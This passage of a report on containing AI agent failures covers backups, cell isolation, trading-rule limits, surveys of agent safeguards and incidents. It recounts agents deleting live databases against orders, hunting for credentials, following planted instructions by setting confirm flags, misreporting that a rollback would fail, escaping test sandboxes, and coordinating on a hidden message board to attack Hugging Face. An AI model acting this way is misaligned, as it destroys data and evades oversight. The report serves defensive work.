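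The remedy, which Cordon uses, is to keep a record of outside actions where restoration does not affect it, and to use the same reference number for every retry so the payment service can recognise a duplicate. This does not help if the original mistake came from the agent's model or instructions, which restoration leaves unchanged. An agent that mistook the customer table for test data may well do so again. The shop should revoke the agent's credential before restoring the table, and return it only after finding the cause.

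### Keeping backups out of the agent's reach

Every form of rollback depends on a copy or log that survives the failure. When a STRATUS agent tries to delete a file, its tools move the file to a backup volume instead. Cordon lets an agent's commands write only to a temporary copy of the workspace, so they cannot damage the original. Both designs reduce the risk of permanent loss, but neither paper tests an agent that tries to destroy the backups.

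For the shop, the simplest protection is a backup service under a separate account. The service reads the database with its own credential and writes the copies to storage for which the agent has no credential. The password to that storage also has to stay off any machine the agent can search. If the agent needs to start a backup itself, as in the earlier policy on deletions, it can have permission to request one but not to change or delete existing copies.

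Even then, the rule for discarding old copies matters. If the service keeps the latest seven, an agent that requests seven backups of a ruined table pushes out every good copy without deleting anything. Keeping each copy for a fixed number of days prevents this, but that number has to exceed the time it takes to notice a problem. With seven nightly copies, corruption that began ten days ago is in all of them. Also keeping one copy a month for a year would cover problems discovered late, though the shop would have to recover up to a month of later changes from its logs.

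### Harm that the tests do not count

Few researchers have studied rollback for agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running between tasks, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any rollback mechanism. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reports that evidence on the reliability of agent applications comes mainly from code repositories and test environments, with only one study of live use.

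In most of the tests described here, the failure is also obvious immediately. A booking returns an error or a service crashes, and the repair begins at once. A mistake such as upgrading the wrong customer produces no error, and the longer it goes unnoticed, the more time other people have to act on it. No team varied that delay to see how quickly the chance of full recovery falls. Researchers could easily do so by starting the same repair after a minute, an hour and a day of simulated business.

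The largest omission is harm to people outside the deployer's systems. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines a failed task as properly finished if rollback or compensation leaves no invalid side effects. Researchers can check that for files and bookings, but not for a customer's bank balance or decisions. In the lamp example, a test would count the $25 refund as a complete recovery even if the charge made the customer's rent payment bounce. Measuring such losses would require simulated customers who spend money, read messages and make plans, or records of what real people lost and how much they got back.

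## What cloud computing and automated trading teach about limiting the spread of a failure

A failure is easier to repair when it has done little damage. Cloud companies and stockbrokers have years of practice at keeping one fault in a fast automated system from reaching every customer or emptying the firm's accounts. Their software was more predictable than an AI agent, but its failures still cost people money.

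### Dividing customers into cells

A cloud service usually spreads customers' requests across many servers. If any server can handle any request, the service easily survives an ordinary breakdown because the other servers take over the work. This arrangement is dangerous when a request itself causes the breakdown. *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding*, an article by an engineer at Amazon Web Services, describes how such a request disables one server, then disables the next server that takes it over, and can soon bring down the whole service.

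Engineers divide a service into cells, also called shards, each with its own servers and its own share of the customers. With eight servers in four cells of two, a harmful request can disable only the cell that receives it, and three quarters of the customers are unaffected. The drawback is that each cell needs more spare capacity. When one of eight shared servers fails, the other seven each take on about 14% more work, but in a cell of two, the remaining server has to do twice as much.

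### The arithmetic of shuffle sharding

Shuffle sharding also gives each customer two servers, but lets the pairs overlap. There are 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 ways to choose two servers from eight. Suppose the service spreads its customers evenly over the 28 pairs, and one customer's request disables servers 1 and 4.

- One pair in 28 consists of servers 1 and 4, so 3.6% of customers lose both servers.
- Twelve pairs contain either server 1 or server 4 along with one of the other six, so 43% of customers lose one server.
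- Fifteen pairs contain neither, so 54% of customers lose nothing.

The fault fully cuts off about one customer in 28, compared with one in four under fixed cells. This depends on customers' software retrying failed requests. Without retries, the 12 in 28 customers who lost one server would lose about half their requests. The total share of failed requests would then be 1/28 + ½ × 12/28 = 1/4, the same as with fixed cells.

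Using more servers limits the spread of a failure much further. Amazon's Route 53, which directs internet traffic to the right addresses, assigns each customer's domain to four of 2,048 virtual servers. That allows about 730 billion combinations, so Amazon can ensure that no two domains share more than two servers.

Shuffle sharding protects better against outages than against leaks. Suppose the online shop keeps each customer's records on two of eight servers, and its agent obtains a credential for servers 1 and 4. If the servers don't copy deletions to one another, the agent can destroy both copies for only one customer in 28. But it needs only one copy to leak a record, so it can read the records of 13 customers in 28, or 46%. If the servers were grouped in fixed pairs, a credential for one pair would expose only 25%. The shop should therefore use fixed pairs for confidential data.

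### Staged release, rate limits, caps and circuit breakers

New software often causes failures. The AWS architecture blog gives service owners two goals, to have fewer failed releases and to limit the effect on customers when one fails. In a staged release, a company with 20 equal cells might update one and wait a day. A fault that appears during that day affects 5% of customers, but one that appears only under rarer conditions can pass through every stage unnoticed.

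Other devices restrict a program while it runs. A *rate limit* sets how many actions the program can take in a given time, and a *spending cap* sets how much it can spend in total. A *circuit breaker* automatically halts an activity when a measurement crosses a threshold, for example when the error rate rises above 5%. Stock exchanges use the same name for rules that pause trading after a sharp fall in prices. In the severity model, a rate limit lowers *r*, a circuit breaker shortens *T*, and a spending cap sets *C*.

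A rate limit without a cap only delays a loss, but the delay can give someone time to stop it. In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup meant to sell $58 million of shares and accidentally created an order for $444 billion. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that the firm's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the rest of the day. By the time the trader cancelled the order, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion, less than 1% of what it had received.

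The gradual selling worked as a rate limit and gave the trader time to react. A hard limit on the size of the whole order would have worked much better, since the $1.4 billion sold was still about 24 times the intended amount. Citigroup had no such limit, and the trader could dismiss its pop-up warning without scrolling through all the alerts.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its order router, the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explains what happened in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

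The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting for switching on Power Peg. A technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

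When orders with that setting arrived on August 1, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders without registering that it had already filled the customers' orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other stocks that it did not own. The trades also moved prices, so some other investors paid more or received less.

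Knight released the new code in stages, starting on July 27. The staged release did not expose the problem because the stock exchange programme that used the code did not begin until August 1. Before the market opened that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error. Nobody acted on them, since Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and staff did not generally read them.

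The router had no control that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. Such a check could have detected the fault quickly, since the router was sending out millions of orders to fill 212. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. Knight's main monitoring tool depended on a person watching the screen. The tool did not display the limits, sent no automatic alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

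Knight built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, an average of nearly $2.5 million a second. At that pace, an automatic $2 million limit would have stopped the router within about a second. If Knight had then lost the same share of the position as it actually did, about 7%, the failure would have cost it around $140,000. This is a rough estimate because the trading was uneven and the account also held positions from other sources, which means a limit that low might have interrupted legitimate trading.

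Knight's staff made the failure worse while trying to repair it. They had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so the router kept trading while they looked for the cause. They also removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers run Power Peg too. An engineer who hurriedly restores an agent's old instructions or model could spread a fault in the same way, which is another reason to revoke the agent's access first.

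The SEC criticised both Knight's prevention and its damage limitation. A second person checking the installation could have averted the failure, but the SEC also found that the router's lack of controls worsened the consequences of Knight's earlier mistakes. Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market. It mainly fixed that system and that mistake, without considering whether it could block erroneous orders from any system, whatever the cause.

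### A legal duty to keep limits

By 2012 the law already required brokers to have such limits. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. It covers brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or a similar system, or that give customers access to one. As the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) sets out, their controls must be reasonably designed to:

- reject orders that would exceed a credit or capital limit, set in advance, for each customer and for the firm as a whole
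- reject orders of an unreasonable price or size, whether singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates.

These checks apply before an order reaches the market, whether the order came from a typing mistake, a forgotten function or a clever trading strategy. The financial limits must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer who runs a trading program cannot loosen them. The broker must also review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. FINRA, which supervises American brokers, says in *Market Access* that the rule effectively banned "naked" access, in which customers' orders reached an exchange without these checks.

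This rule is a close legal precedent for requiring limits around an AI agent. It places the duty on the firm that controls access to the market, and a regulator can enforce it before anyone proves an injury in court. It requires the broker's limits to be reasonably designed, but does not make the broker liable for every bad order that gets through.

The best evidence on the rule's side effects is encouraging. *Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity* studied what happened after the last part of the rule took effect in November 2011. The checks slowed orders and drove out some strategies that depended on speed. As a result, traders who offer to buy and sell shares had more time to update their prices when news arrived, and lost less to faster traders. They passed the whole benefit on to other investors through lower trading costs. The study did not measure whether trading accidents became smaller,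 which matters more for limiting damage.

The rule costs fairly little. The SEC (2025) estimated that 500 brokers and dealers together spend 80,000 hours a year complying, at about $448 an hour, plus $10.25 million a year on hardware and software. That is about $46 million a year, or $92,000 per firm. Knight's loss was as large as ten years of compliance costs for the whole industry, so the rule passes Hand's test if it prevents one loss of that size each decade. The estimate does not include the cost of good trades that the limits block by mistake.

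### Limits that are too high to matter

Knight failed a year after the rule first took effect and paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under it. Merrill Lynch had the required limits but set many of them too high to be useful. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) cites one limit of 5 million shares per order for a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day. Erroneous orders disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014, and two stocks briefly fell by 99%.

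*Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, a post on the legal blog SEC Actions, adds that senior managers of the business units chose many of these thresholds. They had a reason to set them high, because strict limits could have interrupted their own units' trading. The shop would have the same problem if the team that depends on the agent chose the agent's cap.

Setting a reasonable limit once is not enough. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, its current guidance to firms, lists failures that inspectors still find:

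- Firms raise a limit for the day without making sure it returns to its old value.
- They exclude some types of order from the checks.
- They rely on several separate controls without considering the total.

An engineer who temporarily raises an agent's cap to finish a large job could easily make the first mistake. Making the increase expire automatically prevents this.

### Nested limits for agents

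Each of these devices has a fairly direct equivalent for the shop's agent.

| Device | Version for the shop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | A separate database and credential for each country | One password may open all of them |
| Staged release | A new model or set of instructions handles one country for a week | A fault may need a rare trigger |
| Rate limit | 60 database calls a minute | Slow damage continues until someone notices |
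| Cap | 500 changed rows per task | Many tasks can each stay below it |
| Circuit breaker | A halt if a tenth of recent edits blank out a field | Some damage looks like ordinary work |

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) recommends nesting several limits on an agent. A sandbox restricts the agent's running program. Further layers restrict which files it can use, which networks it can reach, how often it can call other services, and how much it can spend. The outermost layer represents the most risk the organisation will accept. Huang and Zhou did not test this design pattern.

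Suppose each database call can change up to 10 rows. At 60 calls a minute, a runaway agent could change 600 rows a minute and reach its cap of 500 after 50 seconds. If the shop runs 20 agents and the same fault affects all of them, their separate caps still allow 10,000 rows to be changed. A shared limit of 2,000 rows a day across all the agents would stop them much earlier. Knight had no automatic limit of this kind for the whole firm.

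Limits also have to apply to the actions that can cause harm. Many deployers cap what an agent spends on computing, which protects them from a surprising bill. But this cap wouldn't stop an agent from deleting a customer table, which takes a single short command and costs almost nothing. To limit that harm, the deployer needs to cap the number of rows the agent can delete. For other tasks, it might cap refunds or emails.

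Huang and Zhou advise finding the tightest sandbox in which the agent can still do its job. That seems sensible for access to files and networks. For caps, the shop could set the limit a little above the largest job that was common among last month's legitimate ones, and have a person approve anything larger.

Similar limits already exist for agents that trade shares. In May 2026 the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents to a separate account with its own funds. Axios' *Robinhood launches AI stock trading and credit card* (2026) reports that customers receive an alert for each trade and can pause trading at any time. Customers can also give an agent a virtual credit card and, according to Robinhood (2026), can set a monthly limit on it.

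It is less clear which of these limits the law requires. The Market Access Rule's financial limits are meant to control the broker's exposure, so a customer could lose everything in the agent's account without breaching them. In June 2026, seven members of Congress asked the SEC whether it had required or recommended limits on funding, positions and order size for such agents (Foster and Sherman, 2026).

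### How far the comparison holds

Knight's router could trade only by sending orders, so a check on outgoing orders would have covered everything it did. An agent with a shell may have many ways to act, so the shop should enforce its cap on deletions in the database itself, where the cap applies whichever way the agent uses.

Retrying a failed task can also spread a fault from one cell to another. Suppose a task leads an agent to delete records, and the shop's software then reassigns the failed task to an agent in another country's cell. The second agent may also delete records, just as a harmful request disables one cloud server after another. Automatic retries help in shuffle sharding because the customers who retry did not cause the fault. Here the task itself may be the cause, so the shop should not retry it in a new cell until it knows why the task failed.

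Circuit breakers are less dependable against an agent that has goals of its own. Knight's failure was easy to recognise from the number of orders, and the faulty code did nothing to hide it. An agent that learns the threshold could stay just below it, or spread the damage over several weeks. A hard monthly cap limits slow damage too, but does not reveal it. Automatic limits are still necessary, because an agent can carry out thousands of steps before a person can intervene, as SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) points out.

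Cells offer less protection when every cell runs a copy of the same model. Suppose the shop divides its data into 20 cells, each with its own agent, and each agent has a 2% yearly chance of a failure that destroys $500,000 of data. The expected loss is 20 × 2% × $500,000, or $200,000 a year, the same as for one agent with a 2% chance of destroying all $10 million. If the agents fail independently, the shop is extremely unlikely to lose everything at once. But if one fault, such as a bad model update, affects every copy, the shop still has a 2% chance of losing the full $10 million.

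Amazon's cells reduce the average loss because they stop a harmful request from spreading to every server. Cells also reduce the shop's average loss when the cause is local, such as an instruction an attacker planted in one customer's email. The shop needs staged updates and a cap across all the cells to limit the damage from faults in the model. If the developer can change the model in every cell at once, the shop cannot stage the update, so it should ask for a fixed version that it can replace one cell at a time. Foster and Sherman raise the wider problem that agents trained on similar data may all trade the same way, which could destabilise the market even if each agent stays within its own limits.

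Credentials can also defeat a partition that otherwise works. Robinhood's agents can trade only in their own account, but LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) reports that they can read the account numbers, balances and transaction histories of all the user's accounts. A bad trade can lose only the money in the agent's account, but a leak can expose the user's whole financial history with the broker. The shop would make the same mistake if it gave each country's agent its own credential for editing records but a shared one for reading them. It should separate both by country, and keep any administrator's password that works in every cell out of the agents' reach.

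## What is known about agents in ordinary use

The Market Access Rule requires American brokers to keep limits on their trading programs, but most companies that use AI agents decide for themselves which limits to set. The evidence on what they choose is patchy. It comes from product documentation and source code, one developer's records of its customers' agents, and users' own accounts. These sources cover different groups of agents, so their percentages don't combine into a single figure.

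### What agent products document

Staufer and colleagues compiled the AI Agent Index from what was publicly known about 30 agent products as of 31 December 2025. They read documentation, websites and published papers, and opened accounts or tried demonstrations where they could, but did not test how the agents behaved. The index leaves out agents that only write code and those that companies keep for internal use.

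| Feature with public documentation | Products, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A sandbox or separate virtual machine | 9 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| A safety document about the agent itself, not only its model | 4 |
| Safety tests by an outside party | 3 |

A product missing from one of these counts may still have the feature. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, and only four companies sent substantive comments. But a buyer choosing between products has much the same information as the researchers did, and cannot rely on a sandbox that the maker has never described.

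Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n can run unsupervised, but none had a documented way to stop it. Some business platforms offer only a switch that halts every agent at once. An engineer who suspects one agent may hesitate to use that switch while twenty others are doing useful work, and so take longer to stop the suspect agent.

Seven of the 13 business platforms describe safeguards that customers can set up, but no sandboxing. Containment then depends on the customer, who often knows less about agents than the company selling the platform. HubSpot Breeze, for example, requires a person to approve actions by default, but customers can turn off approval for agents that start automatically.

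### A million actions by Anthropic's customers

Documentation describes what a product offers, but customers may set it up quite differently. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers who build agents on Anthropic's models. Claude, one of those models, read each call along with the instructions and conversation around it, then classified it.

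About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared to make up 0.8% of the actions.

Anthropic sells these models and has an interest in reassuring results, though it is open about the study's weaknesses. When its researchers checked Claude's work, they found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The true share with human involvement is therefore probably below 73%. The sample mixes real work with safety tests. It counts actions rather than deployments, so an agent that makes thousands of small code edits outweighs one that issues a few refunds. Software engineering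 accounted for nearly half of the calls.

The 80% figure is weak evidence about containment, because it counts sandboxes and requests for approval together. Human involvement may account for most of it.

The 0.8% of actions classed as irreversible amount to about 8,000 in the sample. If the shop's agent made 100 tool calls per job and its actions were typical, it would take 0.8 irreversible actions per job on average, but such actions are probably concentrated in agents that send messages or move money. The figure is also uncertain because whether an action is reversible depends on facts outside the record. Claude could read a command to delete a table, but it usually could not tell whether the customer kept a backup.

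Anthropic can follow whole sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent. New users let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is a reasonable way to supervise a long programming task, but users who work this way interrupt only after the agent has begun to act, which is too late to prevent a deletion that takes seconds.

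Human involvement also fell as tasks became harder, from 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Deployers with ambitious tasks and experienced staff therefore most need limits that work without anyone watching.

Other companies seem to give their agents less autonomy. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which drew on interviews and a survey of people who build agents, reports that these builders deliberately limit how many steps an agent can take before a person intervenes. But 69% of agents in the survey retrieved confidential data, and while frequent checks help to catch a wrong refund, they cannot undo a data leak.

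### Approval steps that neither side supplies

Independent researchers have learned more about defaults by reading source code. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to other software. An MCP *server* offers tools, such as one that deletes a database. The *host* is the application that runs the model and passes its requests to the server.

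Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, examined 1,723 open-source hosts on GitHub. They used a language model to classify most of the code and checked samples by hand. Only 37.2% of the hosts required the user's approval before a tool ran, while 77.2% let the user choose in advance which servers or tools were available, which is closer to least privilege. One in five had neither control. Nearly a third of these hosts were developers' tools or background infrastructure, so the figures do not describe consumer products alone.

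A host without an approval step would matter less if servers required confirmation themselves. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated that 90% of destructive tools had no confirmation step of their own, based on 1,000 code repositories listed in MCP's official registry. They counted a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Of the 41 popular open-source hosts and developer kits they examined, 32 had no confirmation step by default, including 16 of the 25 finished applications.

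They then paired 269 destructive tools with each of the 25 applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, after weighting, the tool would run without anyone's approval. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowered this to 47.5%, although for those seven they had to rely on the documentation. The calculation gives every application equal weight, regardless of how many people use it.

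Much of the gap arises because the programmers of servers and hosts each expect the other side to ask the user for confirmation. One server for mapping software skips its own confirmation by default, on the grounds that hosts already check destructive calls. Another server has a tool that deletes a whole database. The tool asks the user to confirm through the host, but if the host cannot display the question, the tool deletes the database anyway. At least four of the hosts neither display such questions nor ask any of their own.

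Some servers require the caller to set a "confirm" flag before a deletion. This adds little protection, because the model can set the flag itself. Yao and colleagues had five inexpensive models read data containing a planted instruction to delete a note. One model never followed the instruction, and the other four deleted the note in 479 of 960 runs. In one condition, the tool required the flag but the planted instruction did not mention it. The models attempted the deletion 169 times and succeeded in 127 of those attempts by setting the flag themselves.

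If hosts asked by default before using any tool that its maker had not marked as safe, the share of host-tool pairs without an approval step would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. But users would also face a prompt for 82.6% of the pairs in which a tool looked risky but was harmless, up from 32.5%. This would add more prompts for people who already approve almost everything. Removing the deletion tool from agents that do not need it would be better.

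Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, examined the settings people give their coding agents. All four researchers work for Red Hat, which sells software to businesses, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. In 2,660 agent setups on GitHub, 6.2% approved a broad class of commands in advance, such as running any Python program. In 9.8%, the configuration named a tool package without fixing its version. This defeats a staged release, because the agent could start using a new version that nobody at the company had tried.

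Together, these problems affected 15.4% of the setups. This figure is based on lines in configuration files, which a user's other settings may tighten or override. The search also favoured projects that advertise their use of agents, whose owners may be more careful or just more enthusiastic than most.

### What users do with the controls they have

Commercial products offer controls, but these are not always convenient. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic review by another AI model, whose decisions they could see little about. ChatGPT's agent mode controls a remote browser, and Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for that browser.

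Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Just under half of the 107 said they read permission requests carefully, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. About 40% let agents run with little active monitoring, which one interviewee described as crossing fingers and hoping for the best. The researchers recruited people through professional contacts and social media, so the sample is not representative.

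A third of those asked said they had become less careful over time. The real share may be higher, since people tend to overrate their own diligence. Salerno and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. When the agent overstepped, a person had usually explicitly approved the action.

More encouragingly, half of the respondents set constraints before the agent started. Most (82.2%) were also more willing to grant a permission if the agent was working in an isolated environment. That is sensible when the isolation is real, but dangerous when the agent can reach more than its user believes, as happened in the best-known accident of 2026.

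### The Replit deletion

The earlier of two well-documented accidents took place in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software company leaders, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, which also hosts the finished software. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was supposed to change, and had told the agent not to act without permission. The agent still ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

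Lemkin described the events publicly as they unfolded. The agent writing the software also had write access to the live data, and nothing outside the model enforced the freeze. By the agent's later account, the damage took seconds. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the database, but he tried one and it worked. After a deletion, the shop should ask its database administrator or hosting company what it can recover, since the agent's answer may be as unreliable as the action that caused the problem.

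A separate database for development would have reduced the loss most, because the same command would then have erased test records and the live application would have kept running. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate development and live databases automatically, which protects customers who would not have thought to ask for it.

### PocketOS and the forgotten token

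The nine-second deletion of April 2026 happened at PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day. The company was using Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a practice copy of a live system.

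Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* describes an agent that ran into a problem with a credential, searched the local files for another, and found a token with broad powers over the company's account at Railway, its cloud provider. The agent then sent Railway a single request to delete a storage volume, and Railway's system carried it out without requiring confirmation. The volume held the live database and its recent backups, so the deletion removed both.

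Nobody at PocketOS had decided to let the agent delete the production database. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that the company had not realised the token allowed this. A list of the agent's intended permissions would have looked fairly safe, so only a search of the machine for usable credentials would have shown what the agent could reach.

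Reports conflict on whether the data was permanently lost. One news report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, says that the deletion wiped out months of customer data, but The Verge and Railway both reported that the data was eventually recovered. Probably the first reports appeared before Railway had restored it. If so, the lasting harm was mainly the disruption. Crane's account follows the disruption over 30 hours, during which rental companies had to serve customers without their reservation system.

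A recent backup in a separate account, with its password stored elsewhere, would have been the most useful single measure, because PocketOS could have restored its own data without waiting for Railway. A token with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion, but the company misjudged what its token could do, and a separate backup still works after that kind of mistake. Particle.news reports that Railway has since added a delay before deletions take effect, so customers can cancel one if they notice it in time.

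### Mistakes and motives

Both agents later produced apologetic explanations, which newspapers called confessions. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had broken explicit rules against destructive actions. A model generates such explanations when asked, much as it generates any other answer, so they are weak evidence of what caused the earlier action. The Verge advises readers to treat details from the chatbot with caution.

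Neither case offers good evidence of a hidden goal, and nobody has reported an attacker. The PocketOS deletion resembles the behavior Jha and colleagues provoked in their experiments, where an agent that hit an ordinary error looked for a way around it. The Replit agent disobeyed a clear instruction, which is an alignment failure in the broad sense used here, but a model can break a rule without any purpose in doing so.

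A backup in another account would have survived the same request even if the agent had wanted to ruin PocketOS. But such an agent would have gone on to look for the backups, so the company would have had to hide the backup's password better.

### Why these accidents cannot give a rate

An accident becomes public only if it does noticeable harm, somebody traces the harm to an agent, and that person decides to report it publicly. Most employees would need a manager's permission to do so, and most companies would rather not worry their customers. Lemkin and Crane were both founders, so they could publish without permission, and each had a supplier to criticise.

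Two reports could therefore reflect very different totals. There were about 20 such losses if companies publicise one in ten, and about 2,000 if they publicise one in a thousand. Nobody knows how many agents were running with access to live databases either, and the number is probably growing quickly. In a separate analysis of Claude Code, Anthropic found that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Reports of accidents could also double even if no individual agent became more dangerous.

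Near misses almost never reach the public. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues described an agent that asked to delete the C drive, the main disk of a Windows computer, even though it was working in a confined environment. Another gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed other projects too. The first practitioner also described refusing several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. It was unclear whether the new method respected the refusals. Such accounts from only 18 interviews suggest that minor overreach is common, although people with strong opinions about permissions may have been more likely to volunteer.

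Recoveries that go unreported also distort the picture of which safeguards companies have. Suppose agents delete the databases of 1,000 companies in a year, and 900 of those companies have a separate backup. If 5% of the companies without a backup go public, and 0.1% of those with one do, the result is five reports from companies without a backup and about one from the rest. Roughly 85% of the reports would then come from companies that suffered only 10% of the deletions. The Replit and PocketOS incidents therefore don't show that most deployers are equally exposed.

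Publicly known accidents probably make deletions look more common, relative to leaks, than they are. When an agent deletes a database, the business stops within minutes and everyone there knows something has happened. If an agent slowly corrupts records or sends a customer list to the wrong address, the company may never find out, or may blame a person.

Anthropic's sample of tool calls covers nearly a million actions but does not record how many of them did harm. A developer could estimate a rate by following a random sample of deployments for a year and asking each customer about every failure, including those that a backup or an alert employee had made harmless.

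## What happened when agents at AI laboratories reached outside systems

AI laboratories keep transcripts of their model tests, so their accidents are better documented than a deletion at a small company. In 2026, agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute acted against outside organisations and people that nobody had meant to involve. The published accounts often include who noticed the harm and the exact dates it began and stopped.

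All these agents were taking tests of hacking ability. In a typical test, called capture-the-flag, an agent has to break into a practice target and retrieve hidden text. The testers switch off the filters that normally block hacking because they want to measure the most a model can do. This made the agents far more likely to attack something than a customer's coding agent is, so their failures can't be used to predict how often customers' agents will fail in the same way. The cases are more useful for judging how well barriers, alarms and stop switches work.

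### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They were mostly looking for answers to the test. According to a technical report by OpenAI, each agent worked in a sandbox without direct internet access, but the sandboxes shared an internal service for installing software, and that service could reach the internet. Agents escaped by exploiting flaws in the service, some previously unknown. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

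The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They downloaded four private code repositories, collected keys to databases, cloud accounts and the staff messaging system, and copied some private data into public datasets. In under 13 hours, they went from access to one server to administrator access across several clusters of machines. OpenAI reports that its own customers' data was not affected.

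The shared service also let the damage spread further, because agents that OpenAI had meant to work separately used it to leave messages for one another. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) cites an independent investigation which found that roughly 1,200 agents used this improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack. An agent that found a working password could post it for all the others.

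### Warnings that did not stop the test

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the board.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test did not need to stop.
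- On 4 July, the agents' heavy activity crashed the shared service. Responders found that agents had gained administrator rights, so they revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. The tests resumed on 7 July.

Rebuilding the service erased the message board, but the same kind of agent then returned to similar tasks in a similar environment. By the end of 8 July, agents had regained internet access and set up a new board. Three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems. Knight Capital made much the same mistake in 2011, when it responded to a failure mainly by fixing the one system that had failed.

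Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, but could have noticed it sooner. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that Hugging Face's security software correctly linked the first signals and identified an attack, but failed to alert the on-call team. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

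OpenAI's own alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, concerned agents' activity inside OpenAI's systems. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, took control of a machine outside their container and created an administrator account. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a new rule for the most severe alerts. Responders should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. For the alert of 19 July, the rule would have required a pause by about 12:33, two hours before the agents read those passwords and keys.

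The time to stop depends on which action counts as the first harmful one. Responders began stopping the tests about eight and a half days after the first theft of Hugging Face's data, although the attack on Hugging Face itself lasted only about three days. The time to stop was 54 days if counted from the first unauthorised internet access through the shared service on 26 May.

Repair took much more than restoring files. Responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and began rebuilding a whole cluster, including its database and storage. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found key material from the previous activity that the earlier clean-up had left behind, and used it to regain administrator access. The online shop should therefore replace every key that a failed agent could have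 read, even if it has restored all the data.

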